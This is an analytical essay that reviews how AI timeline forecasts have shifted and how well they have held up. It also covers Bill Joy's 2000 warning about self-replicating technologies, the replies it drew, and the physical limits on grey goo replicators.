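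The results of these surveys also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164 but still 69 years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Many respondents probably gave a date without working out what the question implied. According to Sarma and colleagues, rewording even a single milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

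The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published later dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median date for AGI was 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The Institute's demanding definition requires AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and an unconditional median later than that.

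Metaculus had dates near Kokotajlo's. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of specified tests, in August 2028. At one point in the preceding year, they had expected it in April 2027. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) records that the date was also 2028 in October 2022, so over almost four years the forecast moved earlier and then back to 2028.

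The next table compares forecasts from 2022 with later ones. The dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland are from April 2026, before their November revision.

| Forecaster and milestone | In 2022 | Latest before November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, machines better at every task | 2060 | 2042 (December 2024) | 18 years earlier |
| Lifland, AGI | 2050 | About mid-2033 | About 17 years earlier |
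| Metaculus, "general AI" with harder tests | 2040 | October 2032 | About 8 years earlier |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 2028 | August 2028 | Almost none |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 | About mid-2029 | About 2 years later |

### Why some dates moved earlier and others later

The distant forecasts moved much earlier, and the nearest, Kokotajlo's 2027, moved slightly later. One would expect this if everyone saw the same progress. Chatbots that could write programs and pass examinations surprised a researcher who had thought AI was forty years away. Kokotajlo already expected such things, and he would have needed to see even faster progress to keep his date.

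Near dates can also slip simply because time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2050. If 2030 ends without AGI, her new median is the date by which she had originally given it a 57.5% chance (15% plus half of the remaining 85%), which is about 2044. Her median has moved four years later, though she has learned only that AGI did not come early. The effect is strongest when the date is close. When the Metaculus forecast was April 2027, its forecasters must have thought the event had a considerable chance of happening in the months that followed, and it didn't. The effect is smaller for Kokotajlo in 2025, because he had not put much probability on that year.

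"Weakly general AI" requires one system to pass every test on the list, including a formal Turing test and an old Atari game. Somebody has to run those tests, so the date could slip if nobody does, even while AI improves quickly.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it independently. This agreement is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look. Teams in the Institute's 2022 tournament cited other people's earlier dates as a reason to give earlier dates themselves, and named particular reports. Kokotajlo changed his forecast after a conversation, and Lifland changed his after spending time with people who expected earlier dates. Mother Jones describes the people raising the loudest alarms as a small world. One influential but mistaken argument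 can therefore push several of these dates in the same direction.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of test scores are the easiest to check, and they have repeatedly been too low. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, and the best model reached 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Lifland changed his date in 2022 because of these two results.

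The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, only some of whom specialised in AI, made forecasts about disasters and the technologies that might cause them. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy. Forecasting ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

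When the Institute scored the questions that had come due by the summer of 2025, both the superforecasters and the AI experts had been too cautious about AI. The superforecasters had given chances of about 9% and 7% to the scores AI achieved on MATH and MMLU, and the experts about 21% and 25%. In July 2025 AI systems solved enough problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad for a gold medal, which the superforecasters had given about a 2% chance of happening by then and the experts about 9%. The experts were closer, but one tournament with a handful of related AI questions can't show that experts are better in general, since a single surprise (language models improved faster than expected) could have skewed all the answers.

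The misses continued after ChatGPT. In 2026 the Institute judged from recent test results that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. The same panel produced the 2050 date. Experts who underestimate progress on tests may also expect AGI too late, but not necessarily, because they may be right that high scores are a poor guide to usefulness at work.

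The tournament's long-range AI forecasts are still open. They are much more cautious than most of the dates above.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
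| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |

"Advanced AI" means a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-style programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. Only nine AI experts forecast a date for it, and only five answered the question about Bostrom, so their figures are uncertain.

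The Institute could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant questions it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants do well by predicting what other careful forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think hard, but it may also reward them for agreeing with one another. The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI did fall by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%.

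The answers were not very consistent either. The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, but in a follow-up survey they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour, or to an equally profound change. About 26% of them gave this at least an even chance, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years. They also put the chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year at 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. The last difference is tiny and both figures are medians, but together these answers suggest that many participants had no settled view of the long run. Hadshar adds that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and that there is little evidence about how well their skill carries over to AI or to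 forecasts of several decades.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's group made the opposite mistake, predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data pointed to "more like 75%". They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace.

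The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the second method worse. They were also grading their own work, so the exact percentage should not be taken too seriously. Their finding that the scenario was too fast is more credible, because self-serving graders would have had no reason to reach it.

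A grade that measures actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace can be used to estimate new dates for its events. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, they would run from summer 2027 to the end of 2028. Before allowing for any speed-up from AI itself, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower progress than this simple calculation implies, because growth in computing power and research staff may slow. The method also assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed.

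The results behind the 65% average varied widely. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centre construction. The extra speed that AI gave to programming and research, which drives all later events in the scenario, was only 17% of what had been predicted. Revenue at the leading AI companies was 80% of the prediction. In a comment on the post, a member of the forecasting team replied that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

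In February, the speed-up from AI was the weakest prediction in *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues believed that it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have improved enormously in those nine months, but the evidence also changed. The forecasters used their own estimates in February and METR's estimate for one company in November. It is too early to count this as a success for *AI 2027*.

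Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* drew the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. Naam argues that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can mark. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, whereas METR's report was about Anthropic alone. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and neither can settle the matter until the companies release comparable figures.

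### Too slow on test scores, too fast on society?

The record since 2020 partly supports a common impression that forecasters underestimate what AI can do in tests and overestimate how soon it will transform the world. The part about tests is well supported for broad groups of experts and superforecasters, who underestimated AI's results in 2022 and 2025 and apparently again in 2026. Similarly, AI wrote text and code sooner than experts had predicted in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. But the error may depend as much on who makes the forecast as on what it is about. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than any other forecast in these comparisons, and much of what it overestimated was test scores.

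There is much less evidence about forecasts of AI's effects on society. Scott Alexander, the editor of Astral Codex Ten, considered Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. He is a friendly judge, since he went on to co-write *AI 2027*. The 2021 scenario predicted that AI propaganda would play a large part in politics, but Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* team as conceding that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". The low score for faster programming also suggests that AI has had less effect than forecast. Revenue, however, which measures what customers will pay for, was higher than forecast.

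Most of the forecasts of a transformed society have deadlines in 2027 or later. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while Kokotajlo expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so at least one of these forecasts will soon look wrong.

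## What did Bill Joy warn of in 2000, and how was his warning received?

In the spring of 2000, Bill Joy argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might end the human species, and that the only realistic protection was to give up the most dangerous research (Joy, 2000). Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Most forecasters of thinking machines have asked when they will arrive, but Joy accepted that they might arrive by 2030 and asked whether people should build them at all.

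### From a hotel bar to relinquishment

Joy dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would turn into robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had regarded such ideas as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled him most. It describes a future in which machines can do everything better than people. People might then let the machines make the decisions and come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide, or a small elite might keep control and have no further use for everybody else. Readers learn only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber,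 whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the bombings murderous but thought the reasoning still needed an answer.

Joy found no reassuring answer to his concerns. In his book *Robot*, Hans Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America, which better-adapted mammals from the north wiped out within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was thinking of people merging with machines, and he may be right about that, but a gradual change can still end badly.

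Joy's own argument starts from the fact that a bomb goes off only once, while a robot, microbe or nanomachine that can copy itself may become many. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that runaway copying could at worst bring down a network. He warned that the new technologies could do the same kind of damage in the physical world.

Joy added that the new technologies would be much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, which required rare materials, closely guarded information and large plants. He wrote that "knowledge alone" would be enough, and called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He therefore feared individuals and small groups more than states. His example came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a disease to avenge his murdered family. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician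 rather than a molecular biologist. He thought commercial development increased the danger, because governments had built the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, in small steps that each looked sensible.

Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough is the weakest part of his argument. Making a dangerous virus also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. These are far easier to get than enriched uranium, so the contrast with nuclear weapons holds, but Joy gave little evidence for the extreme form in which he stated it.

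Much of the essay retells the history of the atomic bomb, because Joy thought his colleagues were repeating it. Robert Oppenheimer's team at Los Alamos began work because it feared Hitler would get the bomb first. The work continued after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. The physicists went ahead with the first test even though an early calculation had suggested the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere (a revised one put the chance at three in a million). Oppenheimer then helped draft a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The plan failed, and by 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver. Scientists started the Pugwash Conferences on arms control in 1957, which Joy considered about fifteen years too late.

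Joy considered two alternatives before settling on relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Leaving Earth would mean abandoning most of humanity, and the danger might follow the emigrants. Defensive technology might be as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop. Eric Drexler had proposed protecting the biosphere with an immune system made of nanomachines, but Joy feared that it would attack the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks its own body.

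Joy's precedent for giving up research was biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, and a treaty banned them in 1972. He wanted a comparable verification system for the new technologies, on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Companies would have to open their work to inspection, and might get new protection for their intellectual property in return. He did not list the research he wanted people to give up.

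The biological and chemical weapons treaties are a weaker precedent than Joy made them sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest ever. The convention has never had an inspection system. Negotiators were trying to add one when Joy wrote, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, who have verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that governments declared. But they look for factories and stockpiles, and Joy's central point was that the new technologies would need neither.

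### Grey goo's small part in the essay

Grey goo takes up about 200 of the essay's roughly 11,000 words (press reports gave the length as 20,000), not counting a passing mention and a footnote. Joy quoted Drexler's description of artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, and added that a simple laboratory accident could cause this. The footnote compares grey goo with ice-nine, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes the oceans. Joy also worried about deliberate attacks with nanomachines, which could be designed to harm only one region or only people with certain genes.

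Joy had changed his mind about nanotechnology twice. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that researchers could not ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical, and Joy went back to Drexler's book in alarm. But a molecular switch does not build anything, and Joy's essay does not explain how engineers would get from molecular circuits to an assembler.

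Grey goo is an extreme case of Joy's argument about copying, but most of the argument doesn't depend on it. If assemblers turned out to be impossible, engineered diseases and self-copying robots would worry him just as much.

### A million times as powerful by 2030

Joy gave dates for the technologies but no probability of extinction of his own. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30%, and Kurzweil's view that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through".

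| Joy's forecast | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics matures and becomes "enormously lucrative" | By 2010 | Passed unfulfilled |
| The breakthrough that makes assemblers possible, "quite likely" | By about 2020 | Passed unfulfilled |
| Machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, built in quantity | By 2030 | True of large machines, not yet of home computers |
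| Computing power makes an intelligent robot possible | By 2030 | Still open |

The third forecast is the easiest to test. A millionfold increase in 30 years is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article on Joy's campaign, Dixon (2000) gave the speed of a personal computer at the time as about 1,000 megahertz, or a billion clock ticks a second. Assuming one arithmetic operation per tick, a machine would have to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second to fulfil the forecast.

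| Machine | Ordinary operations per second | Multiple of a personal computer in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 2000 | 10⁹ | 1 |
| Nvidia graphics card, 2022 ($1,599) | 8 × 10¹³ | 80,000 |
| Nvidia graphics card, 2025 ($1,999) | 10¹⁴ | 100,000 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia AI chips, 2025 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 million |

By early 2025 a doubling every 18 months should have produced a 93,000-fold increase, so that year's graphics card was almost exactly on schedule. This comparison slightly overstates Joy's accuracy, because processors in 2000 could manage up to four operations per tick on suitable work. Counting those would put the card about three years behind schedule.

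Progress in ordinary arithmetic has also slowed. The 2025 card is only about a quarter faster than the 2022 one, and at that rate another tenfold increase would take more than twenty years. A home computer is therefore unlikely to reach the millionfold mark in ordinary arithmetic by 2030, though the 2025 card has already reached it in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. But Joy wrote of "machines" and set no limit on their price or size. Data centres now install thousands of racks like the one in the table, at a few million dollars each, so the forecast as worded has come true early.

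Joy's forecast about computing power came true by a different route from the one he expected. He had thought that silicon would reach its limits in about 2010 and that molecular electronics would take over. Instead, engineers kept shrinking silicon transistors and ran thousands of simple processors in parallel on one chip, while clock speeds rose only about sixfold.

Joy thought that a millionfold increase in computing power would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". That would give a speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain but only a twentieth of the one Kurzweil published in 1999. Joy also knew that speed would not be enough, since he had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable and had never felt that he was designing anything intelligent.

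### The first reports

The magazine went on sale on Monday 13 March 2000, three days after the Nasdaq share index reached the peak of the dot-com boom. Reporters were struck most by who had written the essay. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, published in the *Washington Post* on 12 March, Garreau (2000) stressed that the warning came from a man who had invented much of the technology in question. (Kelly later named the supposed law about forecasters' lifetimes partly after Garreau.) In the *New York Times*, Markoff (2000) called Joy an "unlikely prophet" who was departing from his industry's habitual optimism. Reuters described the essay as a rare cry of caution from a booming industry.

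Garreau reported that the new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy's essay is vaguer about timing. The closest he comes to dating a disaster is his remark that, if Kurzweil and Moravec are right, people might have to leave Earth by the middle of the century.

According to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short item about the attention he drew, Joy appeared on seven American and Canadian broadcast outlets between 13 and 17 March, including National Public Radio and Fox News. Wired's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), recorded that reactions began to arrive within hours. It also quoted a report in the London *Times* that people were comparing the essay with Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. The comparison is generous, because Einstein's letter reported recent experiments on nuclear chain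 reactions, and nobody in 2000 had any comparable result on assemblers or intelligent robots.

Some early readers engaged with Joy's argument. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, in the British technology news site The Register, called the essay a landmark and complained that sensationalists had seized on its quotation from Kaczynski. But the article doubted that verification would work and was cynical about robots. It suggested that AI's poor record might even point to an undiscovered law that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was already evidence against such a law, at least for a single skill, because none of the computer's programmers could have beaten him.

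The response in Silicon Valley was cooler. Chaudhry (2000) reported in *Valley to Bill Joy*, a Wired News article of 5 April whose headline ended in a snore, that the Valley was "not impressed". Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) noted that Joy had last drawn wide press coverage two years earlier, for promoting Sun's networking technology. In *Joy to the World*, the writer Virginia Postrel mocked him as a techno-celebrity in stylish black, "as earnest and elitist as a Harvard professor". Remarks like these may explain why Joy got so much attention, but they don't show whether self-copying machines are dangerous.

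Joy had heard a more dismissive response before he published. People who knew about the dangers told him that experts had already written about them and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied them. He answered in the essay that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it.

### What Brown and Duguid thought Joy had left out

The fullest early reply came from John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) granted that Joy saw the technology clearly, but argued that he left out the governments, courts, protest movements, professional bodies and markets that all shape what becomes of an invention.

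Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home, and pessimists predicted apocalypse. Neither side accounted for the environmentalists, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that together slowed the industry almost to a halt. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of the argument, gives details. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer forecast cars with nuclear engines the size of a typewriter, and wrote that the remaining difficulties were "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100.

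Brown and Duguid compare this way of forecasting to counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", because once somebody has taken the first step, the rest look trivial. They thought Joy had done this three times, when he went from genetic engineering to a deliberate plague, from computer simulations of nanomachines to nanomachines out of control, and from a self-copying peptide (a short chain of amino acids) to a species of robots. Drexler had worked with them at Xerox, where simulations convinced them that molecular machines were possible in theory. But nobody had laid out a route from simulation to a working device, and they expected useful ones to be decades away, which has been right so far.

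They also counted Joy among the prophets whose warnings, in their view, helped prevent the disasters they predicted. One was Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply and, they said, helped prevent famine by raising the alarm. This is hard to believe, because the population has grown about eightfold since Malthus wrote, and farmers fed the extra people with new land, fertiliser and better crops, which farmers would have wanted even if nobody had read him.

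Brown and Duguid's example from genetics has not held up well either. In 2000 protests and boycotts had put the makers of genetically engineered crops on the defensive, and by 2001 Brown and Duguid were quoting a disappointed supporter who called food biotechnology dead. But farmers planted about 190 million hectares of these crops in 2019, up from about 44 million in 2000. Opposition kept the crops out of most of Europe but did not stop them elsewhere.

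Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a five-year-old's linguistic competence and common sense, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. By the early 2020s, large language models had made the claim about language out of date.

Joy and his critics differ most deeply about accidents. Brown and Duguid list the forces that slowed nuclear power, including the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, who became worried because reactors there had failed. A society can survive a disaster of that size, learn from it and regulate the next plant. Joy's essay had already argued that people could not risk even one accident with certain self-copying machines, and that those who leave doing the right thing until last may lose the chance to do it at all. If he was right about the size of the danger, the history of nuclear power offers little reassurance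 about such machines.

Brown and Duguid had a better objection to his remedy. In 2001 they wrote that his proposals, such as having conscientious scientists refuse dangerous work, looked weak compared with the threat he described, and that so much gloom might make people feel that nothing could be done. This is not quite fair to Joy, who also asked for inspections and treaties, but he wrote much more about the danger than about how any of these measures would work.

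### A reply from a nanotechnologist

Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written a master's thesis on self-replicating machines, had the same fear fifteen years before Joy. After reading Drexler's book, he was depressed for months about grey goo. His *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000) reprinted Joy's essay with his objections between the paragraphs.

He reported that people in Drexler's circle had soon found grey goo harder to design than they first imagined. John von Neumann had described a self-replicating machine half a century earlier, and nobody had yet built one. Anyone who could build one, he added, could quite easily design it never to mutate. That would help against a machine that evolves out of control after an accident, but not against people who deliberately designed one to spread, who were Joy's greatest worry.

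Most of Toth-Fejel's reply concerns Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He accused Joy of accepting Kaczynski's premises, especially the idea that people whose work nobody needs are worthless. He also thought the choice between rule by machines and rule by an elite was a false one. He argued that if researchers understand intelligence well enough to build it, they will also understand it well enough to make people more intelligent. This doesn't follow, because engineers can copy, enlarge and rewrite a program as often as they like, whereas changing a living brain means using surgery, drugs or genetic changes, with years of trials to find out what went wrong. A person can also fear a ruling class that considers idle people worthless without sharing that view.

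### Kurzweil accepts the danger and rejects the remedy

Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy had prompted the warning, agreed with him about the risks but not about relinquishment. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that giving up whole fields would deprive the sick and the poor of the benefits, would take a totalitarian government to enforce, and would still fail. He expected the work to move underground, where the least responsible people would continue it while responsible researchers lost the means to build defences.

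He took computer viruses as his model. Programmers release new ones all the time, others write protection against them, and the damage stays bearable. Joy's essay contains the obvious objection that a computer virus at worst disables machines. An engineered disease can kill people in the weeks or months before there is a vaccine.

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than it seemed. Kurzweil supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and Joy had asked people to give up only certain kinds of knowledge. In October 2005 they published a joint article in the *New York Times* criticizing American officials for putting the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a public database. They called this extremely foolish because the sequence amounted to the design of a weapon.

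Joy and Kurzweil also called for a crash programme to develop defences against new viruses. This was a move towards Kurzweil's position for Joy, who had written in 2000 that nobody could build a shield against genetic engineering in time. The 1918 genome stayed public, so the two failed to bring about the relinquishment of even a single file.

### Joy after the essay

Joy campaigned hard for a while. Dixon counted at least one talk or article a week up to October 2000, when the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton invited Joy to lecture. The essay was still getting "a lot of buzz" in July, according to Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership. Early in 2001 it prompted a public forum at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco. A press report reposted under the heading *Re: Bill Joy again* lists the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the local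 Episcopal diocese among the sponsors.

In April 2001 Joy remarked that the high-tech world had barely responded. This seems harsh, since the research director of Xerox had answered him twice. But Joy had asked researchers to give something up, and had received lectures, forums and rebuttals instead.

Joy left Sun in September 2003. *Sun Microsystems' Co-Founder and Chief Scientist Resigns* (pbokelly, 2003) quotes a press report in which he said he had no immediate plans but had often talked with John Doerr, of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, about backing his next enthusiasm. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for *Wired* that December, Reiss found him still worried about greedy markets and reckless science. Reiss saw "a striking display of ambivalence" in Joy's 2000 essay, and Joy's career supports that reading. He joined Kleiner Perkins in January 2005. *Silicon Valley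 Saga* (Grimes, 2005) reported the move in the *Wall Street Journal* under a headline about a technology guru who "flips to the money side". A year later the firm set up a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attack. The work fitted his fears about genetic engineering, but it meant speeding up research when he had become famous for proposing to stop some of it.

### Grey goo gets away from the essay

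Grey goo stayed in public view longer than Joy's other topics. Drexler had described it in 1986, but the science writer Philip Ball says it didn't really reach the public until Joy's essay. Ball also links it to Michael Crichton, whose 2002 thriller *Prey* features swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve and infect people, according to University of Toronto Magazine. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) noted that nanotechnology also appeared in literary fiction, in a scene from Will Self's *Dorian* set among frozen heads and bodies, and described visions of grey goo as "probably wide of the mark". Hollywood used the idea in the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* describes the film's giant robot dissolving into a cloud of self-copying insects that devour whatever they meet.

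In Britain the grey goo story became associated with Prince Charles, now King Charles III. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column from September 2026, says he asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to look into nanotechnology but never used the words "grey goo". The Society judged the scenario too remote to concern regulators. Even Drexler, who had started the publicity, complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate.

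The essay became a subject for students to debate. Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for “Why the Future Doesn't Need Us”* opens with the question of what authority Joy has to write on technology. The question is fair, because he was an expert on computers but, by his own account, a generalist on everything else, including genetics and nanotechnology, the two technologies in which he feared the worst accidents.

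Recent readers have returned to Joy's essay because of AI. Ball's *Aeon* essay, *Techno-pipe dreams*, likens grey goo in the late 1990s to superintelligent AI today, as the creation that is supposed to destroy its makers, and warns against falling for Silicon Valley's magical thinking again. It presents nanotechnology as Joy's main worry and says he learned from Kurzweil that nanotechnology promised the singularity. Joy's text supports neither claim very well. He gave robots and engineered diseases at least as much weight, he had known Drexler's book since the 1980s, and the body of his essay never uses the word "singularity". The Register wrote in the week the essay came out that he was "particularly exercised" by robots. Readers who remember the essay as a warning about grey goo will count it as a false alarm, but its warning about intelligent machines gave a date of 2030 and cannot yet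 be judged.

The TechCentral.ie column draws much the same parallel and predicts that in thirty years somebody will write about the great AI panic of the 2020s. It acknowledges that today's loudest warnings come from the people who build AI, and calls this new. It is only partly new, since newspapers in March 2000 emphasized that Joy was an insider. But neither Joy nor anyone else had built an assembler, whereas the people now warning about AI have working systems they can test.

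## Could grey goo happen, and why has it not?

Grey goo has not happened because nobody has built the self-replicating machine that would start it, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone could. The arithmetic of exponential growth behind the fear is correct, but it assumes an unlimited supply of raw materials and energy. Most of the technical debate has been about what such a machine could consume, how much heat it would give off and whether it could work at all.

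### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

Eric Drexler estimated how many atoms a self-copying assembler would need in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes at length. He pictured an assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device reads instructions from a tape of bumpy molecules, and conveyors bring in fuel and building material. The arm pushes atoms or groups of atoms into place, where chemical reactions bond them. To copy itself, the machine also needs several more arms, a simple computer and a way to copy the tape. Drexler counted fewer than 150 million atoms in all, then assumed a billion to be safe.

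He based the speed on enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second. At a million atoms a second, a machine of a billion atoms copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. Every copy also builds copies, so the total doubles each round and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

All 69 billion would weigh about a milligram. The next table continues the doubling, assuming that the machines consist of carbon.

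| Time | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | About 1 milligram |
| 18 hours | 66 | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 106 | More than the carbon in all living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | More than the Earth |

The descendants of a bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth in under two days. This has never happened because bacteria run out of food. The arithmetic alone therefore can't show that assemblers would be dangerous.

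Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. In a later version, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, the machines absorb what they need from a special chemical bath, so they stop multiplying when the bath runs out. To become grey goo, a machine would have to find its own raw materials in soil, leaves and flesh, take them apart and sort the pieces. The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubts that it could do this quickly. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, he points out that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because bacteria depend on other living things for food. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly, and that a replicator probably has to give up speed to live on a wider range of materials. The lichen is only one example and doesn't prove a general law, but it shows why copying times in a well-stocked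 bath are a poor guide to copying times in the wild.

### Freitas's limits

The most detailed calculation came from Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, within weeks of Bill Joy's essay. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) asked how fast replicators could eat the living world ("ecophagy") and whether anyone would notice in time.

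Freitas began with the worst case. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. At that rate, turning all the carbon in living things into replicators would take about 109 doublings, or three hours. Freitas got about two hours because he assumed that half-built copies could join in the work. The machines would also have to spread. Carried by a wind of 10 metres a second, they would need almost a month to cover the globe from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places. An accident in one laboratory would therefore spread far more slowly than a planned attack launched from many places.

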